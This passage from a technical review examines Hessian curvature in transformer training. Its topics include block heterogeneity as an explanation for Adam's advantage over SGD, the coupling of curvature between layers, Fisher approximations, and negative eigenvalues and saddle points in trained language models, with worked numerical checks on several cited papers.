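| Query, and similarly key | 6 | 5, times the prediction error |
| One layer of a linear or ReLU MLP | 2 | none within the layer |

The softmax responds differently when the inputs double. If it didn't, the value block would grow by a factor of 4 and the query block by $2^6=64$. For example, suppose the vectors have a single entry and a token with input $x$ can attend to itself or to a second token with input 0. With all weights equal to 1, the output is $x\,a$ with $a=1/(1+e^{-x^2})$. The curvature in the value weight is then $2(ax)^2$, and the Gauss-Newton curvature in the query weight is $2\big(x^3a(1-a)\big)^2$.

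| Input $x$ | Value curvature | Query curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0051 | 0.00000012 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.0000080 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 0.040 |

Raising the input scale from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the value curvature by 4.1 and the query curvature by 64, as the count of $X$ suggests. From 1 to 2, the value curvature rises sevenfold but the query curvature falls by half, because the token already puts 98% of its attention on itself and small changes in the query hardly alter that. Layer normalisation limits how far the input scale can drift by rescaling each token's vector, which may be one reason why transformers train poorly without it.

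The formulas also contain the other weights. The query block has two factors of $W_K$ and two of $W_V$, so making both matrices ten times smaller would shrink it by a factor of 10,000 and hardly change the value block, as long as the attention pattern stays roughly the same. This fits the measurements of Ormaniec and colleagues, who found much smaller entries in the query block than in the value block of a one-layer GPT-2 before training, when weights are small.

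The exact zero does not carry over to a full language model. MLPs, normalisation and further attention layers follow the value weights, so the logits are not linear in those weights and the residual term can be nonzero. The theorem also covers only the value block, and the second derivatives between value and query weights are not zero even in the single layer.

### Why one step size could be a handicap

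In gradient descent the steepest direction limits the step size and the flattest direction determines how long training takes. Zhang and colleagues built two small quadratic losses to separate the effect of blocks from the effect of the eigenvalues themselves. Both have nine weights in three blocks and the same nine eigenvalues, arranged differently:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
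| Heterogeneous | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 |
| Homogeneous | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 |

The best fixed step size for gradient descent is $2/5001$ in both cases. The distance to the minimum along the flattest direction then shrinks by 0.04% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 5,800 steps. If each block has its own step size, the heterogeneous case needs only about four steps for the same reduction. Block 1, for example, can use a step size of 0.5, which at least halves its error at every step. In the homogeneous case, every block still contains both flat and steep directions, and the first block needs nearly as many steps as before.

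Zhang and colleagues found the matching pattern with Adam, which was far ahead of gradient descent on the heterogeneous loss and level with it on the homogeneous one. Gradient descent itself does not care how the eigenvalues are arranged, because its progress depends only on their values and on the starting point. Strictly, then, heterogeneity between blocks does not slow gradient descent down. It gives Adam an opening that the other arrangement lacks. (This assumes that the random matrices that mix the weights within a block are rotations. Zhang and colleagues describe them as Gaussian matrices, which would change the eigenvalues.)

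They also prove that gradient descent can need a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. A simplified Adam, which has no momentum and keeps the step sizes it derives from the first gradient, needs a number at most proportional to $r\cdot\max_l\kappa_l$, where $\kappa_l$ is the ratio within block $l$ and $r$ depends on the starting point. In simulations of the heterogeneous example, $r$ was below 1,000 at least two thirds of the time. Taking $\kappa_l\approx1$, they conclude that Adam could be five times faster than gradient descent, whose $\kappa$ is 5,000. But the block with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 has $\kappa_l=3$, so with $r=1{,}000$ the bound is 3,000 and guarantees only a 1.7-fold advantage. Their experiments are better support for their argument than the theorem is.

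### Two tests without attention

If heterogeneity is the cause, SGD should also struggle on heterogeneous networks that are not transformers. Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a four-layer MLP that recognises handwritten digits. They multiplied the output of each layer by a constant $c$ between 1 and 15, which they call the degree of heterogeneity. SGD's accuracy after one pass through the data fell as $c$ grew, while Adam's stayed the same.

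The test is less convincing than it looks because the manipulation makes the whole loss steeper and leaves the curvatures of the blocks in about the same proportion to one another. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the output of each of the four layers by $c$ multiplies the final output by $c^4$, which is 50,625 for $c=15$. The derivative with respect to every weight matrix grows by the same factor, so the curvature of all four blocks grows together, by up to $c^8\approx2.6$ billion until the softmax saturates. The search for SGD's step size did not go below $10^{-4}$, so SGD may have failed only because every step size tried was too large. Block spectra for these networks would have settled the question, but the paper does not report them.

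MLP-Mixer, an existing image model built entirely from MLPs, is a better test. Its blocks differ clearly before training and SGD lags behind Adam on it, so neither effect requires attention. Across the seven rows of the first table, SGD does worse as the average distance grows, and Zhang and colleagues propose computing this distance before training to decide whether SGD is worth trying. The seven networks also differ in architecture, data and size, so this trend cannot establish a cause, and they claim only that heterogeneity is one important reason for Adam's advantage.

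### Rival explanations of Adam's advantage

An older theory attributed the gap between SGD and Adam to noise. SGD computes each step from a small batch of data, and on language the resulting errors are occasionally very large. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which the gap persisted when every step used all the data, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (Tomihari and Sato, 2025) cites the same experiments, by Kunstner and others in 2023. In them, SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, did about as well as Adam and much better than SGD.

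Tomihari and Sato therefore study SignSGD in place of Adam and add a second quantity, the size of the gradient in each block. SGD moves furthest in the blocks with the largest gradients. In their fine-tuning experiments, those were often also the blocks with the largest Hessian norms, so SGD takes its longest steps where the loss curves most. Two weighted averages of the block norms express this:

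$$\Lambda_G=\sup_\theta\sum_b\frac{\|g_b\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\|H_b\|,\qquad \Lambda_P=\sup_\theta\sum_b\frac{P_b}{P}\|H_b\| .$$

Here $g_b$, $H_b$ and $P_b$ are the gradient, Hessian and number of weights of block $b$, while $g$ and $P$ are the gradient and number of weights of the whole model. The supremum is taken over the region that fine-tuning explores. Their bound on the number of steps depends on $\Lambda_G$ for SGD and on $\Lambda_P$ for SignSGD. If one block has 1% of the weights, a Hessian norm of 1,000 and 90% of the squared gradient, and the rest of the model has a Hessian norm of 10, then $\Lambda_G=901$ and $\Lambda_P=19.9$.

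This fills a gap in Zhang and colleagues' account, since the spectra alone do not determine how much an optimiser moves in each block. It also points to an architectural cause, because gradients differ most between blocks when layer normalisation comes after the residual connection (the shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output) rather than before the layer. However, the theory compares upper bounds on the number of steps, not the actual numbers. It also assumes that curvature between blocks is small, which Granziol and Juarev found can fail badly even in mid-sized language models.

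Another explanation, which Tomihari and Sato attribute to Kunstner and others (2024), is that Adam copes better with the very uneven frequencies of tokens. The Hessian shows why uneven frequencies could cause trouble. Suppose a model has so far learned only how common each token is, and predicts token $j$ with its frequency $\pi_j$. By the formula $S=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ from the introduction, the curvature in the output weights of token $j$ is proportional to $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$. This factor is 0.0475 for a token that makes up 5% of the text and 0.000001 for one that occurs once in a million tokens, which is 47,500 times smaller. A step size that is safe for the common token therefore barely moves the weights of the rare one.

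All these output weights belong to a single block, so comparing spectra between blocks would miss this kind of heterogeneity. A separate step size for each block would not correct it either, though Adam's separate step size for each weight can. But token frequencies do not explain why SGD also lags behind Adam on ViT-base, which Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet, where each class has roughly the same number of images. Tomihari and Sato add that token frequencies do not fully account for the gap between SGD and Adam in fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset.

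### What is known about trained models?

Most of these measurements were made at the start of training, which limits what they show about a finished language model. The whole-model spectrum is roughly symmetric around zero before training, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared during training, leaving a bulk and outliers. Block spectra measured at the start may change just as much.

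They suspect that heterogeneity between blocks generally falls during training, but leave the question to later work. After they pretrained GPT-2 on 25 billion tokens, the average distance between its blocks' spectra was 18.84 instead of 83.23, measured on Alpaca Eval, a set of instructions with answers. In fine-tuning on this data, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss within 200 steps. They also compared the blocks of ViT-base after 25%, 50% and 100% of training and found that the differences shrank. SGD did better when they switched to it halfway through training than when they used it from scratch.

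The GPT-2 comparison changed both the weights and the text, so part of the drop may come from the text. The pretrained average is still almost 190 times that of the untrained ResNet18. The paper does not report averages for trained convolutional networks, so it remains unknown whether a trained transformer is more heterogeneous than a trained image network.

The size of a block's Hessian also depends on the units of its weights. If $w=10u$, the same network can be written with $u$ as its weight, and the Hessian with respect to $u$ is 100 times larger. Giving one block a step size $m$ times larger than the others has the same effect on training as a change of units that multiplies that block's Hessian by $m$. Large training runs often use such multipliers. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) includes the multipliers from a scaling recipe called CompleteP in both its raw and its preconditioned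 Hessian, to keep each layer's contribution to the spectrum stable as models grow. A claim that embeddings are sharper than MLPs is therefore incomplete without the units, unless it concerns only the shape of the spectrum.

The largest transformer whose blocks Zhang and colleagues compared is GPT-2, with 125 million weights. The estimates described earlier for models with billions of weights are spectra of the whole model. Computing time is hardly an obstacle to estimating a separate spectrum for each weight matrix in these larger models. A Llama-style model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers has about 226 weight matrices. Granziol and Juarev measured 24 seconds per step for a model of this size, so ten Lanczos steps with one probe for every matrix would take about 15 hours.

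Finite differences would also work better on single blocks than on the whole model. A probe of length 1 over 16.8 million weights has typical entries of $2.4\times10^{-4}$, so with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ it shifts a weight of 0.01 by about 26 float32 spacings. In the 120-billion-parameter run, the shift is less than half a spacing.

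## Is curvature confined to single layers?

Curvature is probably not confined to single layers, at least for the full Hessian. In one of the two language models that Granziol and Juarev tested, second derivatives between different layers made up most of the matrix. Spectra of single blocks, like those in the previous section, leave out all of these cross-layer terms. But optimisers that ignore the coupling between layers still work well, so the size of the coupling doesn't show how much it matters in practice.

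### Who relies on the assumption?

The block-diagonal approximation is attractive mainly because it makes the Hessian easier to invert. Each block can be inverted separately, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size. Splitting a matrix into 32 equal blocks therefore reduces the computation by a factor of about 1,000.

K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales the gradient with an approximate inverse of the Fisher information matrix, keeps only one block of that matrix per layer. Researchers often use a variant called EK-FAC to compute influence functions for large language models. GPTQ, a method for storing weights in fewer bits, also treats layers separately, but it uses the Hessian of each layer's reconstruction error rather than of the model's loss. It works as long as rounding errors in different layers don't compound badly.

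*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), a paper on influence functions, states that for cross-entropy loss "the Hessian is the block diagonal matrix of gradient second moments", with one block per layer. This drops all coupling between layers and replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher. Both steps are approximations, and neither follows from using cross-entropy.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write out what the approximation discards from the Gauss-Newton matrix. For layers $i$ and $j$, it is

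$$G_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_n J_{i,n}^\top S_nJ_{j,n},$$

where $J_{i,n}$ contains the derivatives of the logits at position $n$ with respect to the weights of layer $i$. This is large if changes to the two layers affect the logits in similar ways. In the two-weight network, changing $a$ and changing $b$ have exactly the same effect on the output at $a=b=1$, so the off-diagonal entries are as large as the diagonal ones.

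### Does a large vocabulary remove the coupling?

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* that parts of the Hessian become block-diagonal as the number of classes $C$ grows. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, where each diagonal block corresponds to the weights of one class. For an input $x$, the diagonal block for class $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)\,xx^\top$ and the off-diagonal block between classes $i$ and $j$ is $-p_ip_j\,xx^\top$. Before training, every predicted probability $p_i$ is about $1/C$, so the off-diagonal block is smaller by a factor of about $C-1$. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the off-diagonal block is about 8 millionths the size of the diagonal block.

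The result extends to networks with one hidden layer, where the ratio falls as $1/\sqrt C$ between neurons in the hidden layer and as $1/C$ between classes in the output layer. It also holds for squared error, which contradicts Collobert's 2004 explanation based on cross-entropy. Collobert argued that the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the off-diagonal blocks during training, but with two classes the same factor shrinks the diagonal blocks equally.

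However, the blocks in these proofs are single neurons or classes, and the theorems do not cover coupling between layers. Hong and colleagues still cite the theorems to justify block-diagonal curvature in language models, but add that deeper networks need more investigation.

Dong and colleagues examined coupling between layers in an experiment with 8 hidden neurons and 500 classes. Under cross-entropy, the Hessian block linking the two layers started with a striped pattern that vanished during training. They explain this with a formula in which every entry contains the prediction error, which goes to zero as the network fits its data. But that formula includes only the residual term of the Hessian. Differentiating the loss also gives a Gauss-Newton term, which disappears if predictions become certain but not if they are only correct on average.

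A model that chooses between two tokens illustrates the difference. Suppose the log-odds of the first token are $vw$, where $v$ and $w$ are weights in different layers, and $v=w=1$. The model then gives the first token a probability of 73%. If that is also its true frequency, the residual term is zero, but all four entries of the Hessian equal $0.73\times0.27\approx0.197$, so the coupling between the layers is as strong as the curvature within them. A good language model's predicted probabilities are also close to the true frequencies on text like its training data.

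### The masked-probe test

Granziol and Juarev measured the coupling between layers with Hessian-vector products. They drew a random probe $v$ and computed $Hv$. For each layer $b$, they set the entries of $v$ outside that layer to zero and computed the product again. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two products would agree on the entries for layer $b$. They report the length of the difference divided by the length of the full product, and the cosine similarity of the two products. The ± values are standard deviations over layers.

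| Model | Text | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | WikiText | 28 | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 0.311 ± 0.120 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned | Coding problems | 24 | 1.214 ± 0.150 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

The difference between the products is the contribution of the other layers. For a random probe, the average squared length of this difference is proportional to the sum of the squared entries in that row's off-diagonal blocks. The squared relative error therefore estimates the share of the row's squared entries that lies outside the diagonal block. For the Qwen model, this share is $0.941^2\approx0.89$.

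The cosine similarity provides a check on the first row of the table. For a random probe, the contributions from the layer itself and from the other layers should be nearly orthogonal, so the cosine should be about $\sqrt{1-0.89}\approx0.34$. The measured value of 0.31 is close to this, so the first row seems reasonable.

But 89% does not mean that the layers are more strongly coupled to each other than to themselves. If it is spread over 27 off-diagonal blocks of similar size, each has about 3.3% of the squared entries, while the diagonal block has 11%. The diagonal block is then 3.5 times larger than an average off-diagonal one in squared entries, or 1.9 times larger in norm (the square root of the sum of squares). With 28 layers, the relative error falls slowly as the diagonal becomes more dominant:

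| Norm of the diagonal block, relative to a typical off-diagonal block | Expected relative error | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 1.9 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

### Why is the second error above 1?

An average error of 1.21 is strange in exact arithmetic. Reversing the sign of the probe's entries in one layer reverses that layer's own contribution but leaves the other layers' contribution unchanged. So the two are as likely to reinforce as to oppose each other, and the typical error should not exceed 1. An error of 1.21 with a cosine near zero would mean that the other layers cancel the layer's own contribution in most of the 24 layers.

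A few dominant eigenvectors could produce errors above 1 by chance. If a single eigenvector dominated, the two products would be parallel or opposite, so the cosines would be close to 1 or −1. The published cosines vary much less than that. Granziol and Juarev also report that the last layer had a much higher cosine than the rest. A cosine of 0.6 in that layer and 0 in all the others would give a standard deviation of 0.12, close to the measured 0.127.

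Numerical noise fits these results better. Two products consisting entirely of independent noise would have a relative error of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and a cosine of 0. One would expect an error of 1.21 if noise made up almost all of the masked product and just under half of the squared length of the full one. The products are also small: the average difference between them has length 0.0044, which implies a full product of about 0.0036 per layer. For computations in bfloat16, Granziol and Juarev expect an error of about 0.01 in a whole product, or 0.002 per layer if it is spread evenly over 24 layers. In float32, the expected error would be negligible. They don't state the precision, step size or number of probes for this test.

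This explanation is an inference from the published averages. Granziol and Juarev attribute the numbers to strong coupling between layers and conclude that the problem persists or worsens after fine-tuning. If noise is responsible, the second test does not support that conclusion. They could check for noise without computing new products, because the masked products must add up to the full product if the layers cover all the weights.

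### Why do layerwise optimisers work?

The test on the Qwen model used the full Hessian, while K-FAC approximates the Fisher information. The Hessian can be less block-diagonal than the Fisher because its residual term can couple layers even where that term is zero within each layer, as in the ReLU networks mentioned in the introduction. Repeating the masked-probe test with Gauss-Newton products would test K-FAC more fairly.

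Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much ignoring the coupling between layers slows training. They trained a Llama model with 150 million weights by repeatedly minimising a quadratic approximation of the loss built from the full Gauss-Newton matrix. In a second version, they minimised it for each layer separately, holding the other layers fixed, and then combined the updates. The full version reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps and the layerwise version in 78, about 1.4 times as many. SOAP, a strong practical optimiser, needed 292. The comparison between the full and layerwise versions is not exact, because the full version used 240 million tokens per step and the layerwise version 120 million.

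The layerwise version also needed smaller step sizes to remain stable, which is a sign of coupling between layers. Suppose the two weights in the earlier network are both 0.9, so the output is 0.81 instead of 1. Changing either weight alone to 1.11 would correct the error, but changing both gives an output of 1.23, which is a larger error than before. Moving each weight only half as far gives 1.01. Abreu and colleagues choose the length of each combined step with a line search, which tries several lengths and keeps the best. This corrects much of the error from ignoring coupling. Influence functions have no such correction, so their result is weaker evidence that layerwise influence estimates are accurate.

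### An approximation that keeps the coupling

Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, tried to map the coupling in larger models. They approximated the empirical Fisher, which they call the Fisher matrix, with Kronecker products. The Kronecker product $U\otimes V$ replaces each entry $u_{ij}$ of $U$ with the block $u_{ij}V$, so two small matrices describe a very large one.

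They arrange a gradient with $d=nm$ entries as an $n\times m$ matrix $G$. The average of $G\otimes G$ over batches contains the same numbers as the empirical Fisher in a different order. A singular value decomposition of this average (a way to write a matrix as a sum of simple terms in order of size) gives

$$\mathbb E[gg^\top]=\sum_i\sigma_i\,U_i\otimes V_i .$$

The method keeps the largest $r$ terms and replaces the diagonal with its exact value. The program never forms the full matrix, because multiplying by $G\otimes G$ only requires products $GVG^\top$. Each term takes $n^2+m^2$ numbers to store, which for a billion weights is about two billion, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full matrix.

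They compared the approximation with the exact Hessian of a two-layer network with 8,000 weights, using $R^2$, which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. With 16 terms and the exact diagonal, $R^2$ was 42.3%, so the relative error was $\sqrt{1-0.423}\approx0.76$. With one term, $R^2$ was 17.8% with the exact diagonal and 3.2% without it.

Yusupov and colleagues then applied the method to OPT-350M, Qwen2-0.5B, OLMo2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. They consider a single term enough to reveal the structure and used one in their timed runs, which took about 40 minutes for OLMo2-1B. Those runs used 20 batches, so the empirical Fisher had a rank of at most 20. With so few samples, two weights with unrelated gradients typically appear correlated at about 0.22, positive or negative.

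The maps show one number per block of entries. Off the diagonal, this number is the average of the entries, so positive and negative values can cancel. On the diagonal, it is the average squared gradient, which is always positive. The brightness of the maps is therefore a poor guide to how the coupling between layers compares with the curvature within a layer. In OPT-350M, the coupling was weaker in transformer blocks 20 to 22 than in earlier ones.

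### Are value projections the most sensitive weights?

Yusupov and colleagues conclude that the value projections, the matrices that produce an attention layer's value vectors, are the most sensitive weights. In all but the first and last three transformer blocks, they rounded the weights of one layer type at a time to 4 bits or set half of them to zero, and measured the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on WikiText-2. The value projection was the most sensitive type under zeroing in all four models, and under rounding in all but OLMo2-1B.

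But these results are divided by the number of weights damaged. In Qwen2.5-7B, a value matrix has about 1.8 million weights and each large MLP matrix has 68 million, so dividing favours the value matrix by a factor of 37. Yusupov and colleagues also set 90% of the weights to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on five benchmarks, without dividing by size:

| Model | Accuracy before | Drop for value projections | Largest drop |
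|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 43.4% | 1.2 points | 6.8 (first MLP matrix) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 51.0% | 11.7 points | 11.7 (value projection) |
| OLMo2-1B | 63.8% | 5.3 points | 16.2 (MLP up-projection) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 3.2 points | 34.1 (MLP gate) |

The value projection was the most sensitive type in only one model and the least sensitive in OLMo2-1B. The claim seems right per weight in most models but wrong for whole layers. Sensitivity per weight is the useful measure for deciding where to use extra bits, because keeping a small matrix in high precision takes little memory.

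### Does joint damage reveal coupling?

If two layers interact, damaging both might cost more than the sum of damaging each alone. Yusupov and colleagues measured this excess as

$$D_I(P,Q)=\Delta(P,Q)-\Delta(P)-\Delta(Q),$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in perplexity. Among pairs of an attention layer and an MLP layer, the excess was largest for those involving the value projection, which also had the highest values in their maps. They conclude that the interaction is genuine.

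The difficulty is that perplexity is an exponential. Suppose the two kinds of damage are independent, so that their effects on the loss simply add up. Then

$$D_I(P,Q)=\frac{\Delta(P)\,\Delta(Q)}{P_0},$$

where $P_0$ is the original perplexity. If it is 20 and each kind of damage alone raises it to 30, both together raise it to 45, and the excess is 5 without any interaction. It is also largest for the pairs whose members do the most damage individually. Using the loss instead of perplexity would remove this effect.

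Coupling between layers can make the damage from changing them together larger or smaller than the sum of the separate damages. Raising both weights of the two-weight network from 1 to 1.1 gives a loss of 0.044, more than twice the 0.02 total from raising each one separately. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0.0001. Rounding errors in different layers have no obvious reason to be correlated, so even strong coupling might add little loss, on average, beyond the sum of the separate losses.

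In another experiment, Yusupov and colleagues damaged all the MLP layers and retrained one type of attention layer at a time. Retraining the value projections recovered the most performance, while retraining the query and key projections recovered little. This fits their maps, but they did not repeat the experiment with damage elsewhere, so value projections may just be easier to retrain. They acknowledge that the output projection is an exception, because its values in the maps are low but damaging it together with an MLP layer raised perplexity noticeably. They suspect that large changes disturb a few channels with very large activations, an effect that curvature at a single point would not capture.

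### Can the empirical Fisher replace the Hessian here?

Yusupov and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that a converged model lies near a local optimum, but Kunstner and colleagues' argument from the introduction implies that this isn't enough. The assumption is also weakest between layers, where they need it, because the residual term that separates the Hessian from the Fisher may be concentrated there, as it is in ReLU networks.

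The Fisher and the empirical Fisher have no negative eigenvalues, so the squared error of either one in approximating the Hessian is at least the sum of the squares of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. In Granziol's WikiText run on the 70-billion-parameter model, the three negative Ritz values listed earlier account for about 65% of the sum of all squared eigenvalues, so no version of the Fisher could reach an $R^2$ above about 35%. This limit is rough because it depends on the weights of a few outliers from one probe. If the most negative Ritz value stands for exactly one eigenvalue, the limit is 42%.

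In the 8,000-weight test, the 58% error in squared entries comes from both the truncation to 16 terms and the difference between the empirical Fisher and the Hessian. Yusupov and colleagues do not separate the two. The full empirical Fisher for that network has only 64 million entries, so computing its $R^2$ against the Hessian would be easy.

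## Are trained language models at a minimum, and how sharp is the loss there?

Trained language models are probably not at an exact minimum of the loss, because their Hessians still have some negative eigenvalues. Estimates for models with 70 and 120 billion parameters include very large negative ones. But Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, used a method less sensitive to small samples on models with up to 787 million parameters, and found that the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. The largest positive eigenvalue, called the sharpness, depends strongly on the learning rate (the optimiser's step size).

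### What does a negative eigenvalue show?

At a minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, because a small step along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue would lower the loss. A point with zero gradient and no negative eigenvalues is not necessarily a minimum. For example, the loss $a^2+b^3$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but it falls as $b$ becomes negative.

At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a local minimum. If the gradient is not zero, a negative Hessian eigenvalue only means that the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, so a spectrum alone cannot show that a model is at a saddle.

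All negative curvature in a language model's loss comes from the residual term, which weights the second derivatives of the logits by the prediction errors. We would therefore expect more negative curvature on text that the model predicts badly.

### Negative outliers in the largest models

In Granziol's WikiText run on the 70-billion-parameter model, the Ritz values range from −82,222 to 21,408, so the most negative value is nearly four times as far from zero as the most positive. Granziol calls this strange because it implies that the loss would fall steeply in some direction, which is unusual for a trained model.

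The quadratic approximation can hold only over a very short distance in that direction. A step of length 0.01 would lower the loss by $\tfrac12\times82{,}222\times0.01^2\approx4.1$, but a good model's loss on such text is only about 2 and cannot go below zero. For comparison, a vector of 70 billion weights with a typical size of 0.01 has a length of about 2,600. If the curvature persisted over a distance of 0.001, the loss could fall by only 0.04. One could measure the decrease by moving the weights a short way along the Ritz vector and recomputing the loss.

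The negative eigenvalues of Pythia-12B's Hessian disappeared on a larger sample of its training data but not on a larger sample of Wikipedia text. The training data, the Pile, includes English Wikipedia, so the model was probably trained on at least some of these articles, though perhaps with different formatting. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar text. The published plots also show only two sample sizes for each text.

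### Saddle points in low-precision training

Li and colleagues reported saddle points in quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model for storage with only a few bits per weight. The method keeps precise weights $W$, rounds them to a coarse grid $Q(W)$ and computes the loss with the rounded weights. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the method applies the gradient at $Q(W)$ directly to $W$. To find out why training slows down at low precision, Li and colleagues examined the Hessian of a LLaMA-3 model with about a billion weights, using 200 probes, 100 Lanczos steps and 200,000 tokens of training text.

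At every precision, positive and negative eigenvalues had similar total weights. After 80,000 training steps, the spectra looked like this:

| Bits per weight | Largest eigenvalue in magnitude | Share between −0.001 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 63% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 55% |
| 3 | 6.24 | 41% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the weights are stuck in flat regions around saddle points. They also found both positive and negative eigenvalues in the transformer layers of the original full-precision model, so the mixture is not specific to low precision. The embedding layer had no negative eigenvalues. The measurement used only 200,000 tokens, so sampling noise may have produced some of the small eigenvalues of both signs.

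The gradient is also not clearly zero. Its length was between 0.001 and 0.01 times the length of the weight vector. If a typical weight is 0.02, the gradient's length is roughly 0.7 to 7. A step of length 0.1 against the gradient would lower the loss by 0.07 to 0.7, and curvature with eigenvalues of at most 7 would change that by no more than 0.035. Part of the measured gradient is batch noise, so the true gradient may be smaller.

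The proposed remedy, WinQ, adds random noise to the weights before each gradient computation, a technique from earlier theory on escaping saddle points. A few times during training, it also partially resets the weights by moving $W$ part of the way towards $Q(W)$. WinQ reached the same training loss 1.5 to 4 times faster than the best existing method. For the 1-bit model, perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 16.9 to 15.3. It was 16.5 with noise alone and 16.0 with resets alone. The noise has the clearer theoretical link to saddle points but helped less, so the improvement is only weak evidence for the diagnosis.

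### Unfamiliar text, small samples, rounding or a saddle?

Negative curvature may appear because it is measured on text the model did not train on, and the Pythia comparison partly supports this explanation. But Granziol also found negative outliers for the 70-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a dataset so widely used that the model had probably trained on much of it.

The loss in these tests is not the one the models last trained on, which seems to me a more likely explanation for the negative eigenvalues than unfamiliarity alone. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a Llama model on reasoning text, and OpenAI trained its open model further to follow instructions and reason. Neither company was minimising the loss on plain Wikipedia articles at that stage, so there is no reason to expect a minimum there. Pythia-12B is a plain pretrained model, and its negative eigenvalues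 disappeared on its own training data.

Small samples can also create negative eigenvalues. In the simple random-matrix model described earlier, noise widens both ends of the spectrum equally, so it could not explain a negative end four times as long as the positive one. But real sampling errors need not be symmetric, and a few passages that the language model predicts very badly could produce a large negative eigenvalue in a small sample.

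Numerical error is an unlikely explanation for the 70-billion-parameter model, because Granziol used exact Hessian-vector products and the expected error in the Ritz values is about 0.01. Numerical error remains possible for the 120-billion-parameter model, where the finite-difference shifts may have been too small for float32. Both models could be at a true saddle, but confirming this would require showing that the gradient on a large sample is close to zero.

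### Why a single batch exaggerates negative curvature

Suppose that two batches of text have the Hessians

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two batch Hessians can each have a smallest eigenvalue of −1 and still average to the zero matrix, which has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is, on average, at or below that of the Hessian over all the data, so running Lanczos on one batch gives an estimate biased towards negative curvature.

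Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten batches at the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training). The eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalue nearly coincided across batches, and the eigenvalues were similar. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalue were almost at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalues varied a lot, so each batch mostly had its own directions of negative curvature.

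To estimate the smallest eigenvalue over all the data, they repeatedly update a vector $x$ with a new batch at every step:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta_p\,(A_B+sI)\,x .$$

$A_B$ is the batch's Hessian after Adam's rescaling, and $s$ is a trial shift. If the true smallest eigenvalue is below $-s$, the part of $x$ along its eigenvector grows on average. Otherwise $x$ should stay bounded. Directions specific to one batch tend to cancel because the next batch has different ones. The program repeatedly halves the range of possible shifts until it locates the boundary between these two cases.

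The method's estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is always negative, because it is minus the last shift at which $x$ stayed bounded, and that shift is always above zero. Even a Hessian without negative eigenvalues would get a small negative estimate. Noise can also lengthen $x$ when there is no negative curvature, so the size of the estimate is more informative than its sign. In runs of a 43-million-parameter model, the estimate was about −850 before the learning rate fell, a substantial value. A separate simulation, described below, also supports the finding.

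### The edge of convexity

If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$, gradient descent on the quadratic approximation is unstable at every learning rate. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the displacement along the eigenvector by $1+\eta|\lambda|$. With $\lambda=-850$ and $\eta=0.0002$, that factor is 1.17, and the displacement grows 23-fold in 20 steps. A learning rate ten times smaller only slows the growth, which reaches 29-fold after 200 steps. Cai and colleagues prove that momentum does not prevent the growth either.

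Real training remains stable because the loss is not quadratic. In the two-weight example, the quadratic approximation around the saddle at $a=b=0$ is $1-2ab$. Along $a=b=t$ it equals $1-2t^2$, which falls without limit, while the actual loss $(t^2-1)^2$ reaches zero at $t=1$ and then rises.

Cai and colleagues say that training is at the edge of convexity when the smallest eigenvalue is negative but small in size relative to the largest. They call the ratio of the two eigenvalues' sizes the saddleness and set the limit at 0.1. They measured it at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, using text held out from the training dataset.

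The table shows results for three model sizes at the three lowest peak learning rates, with ten checkpoints per run. The last column concerns the edge of stability, which the next subsection explains.

| Parameters | At the edge of convexity | At the edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| 344 million | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
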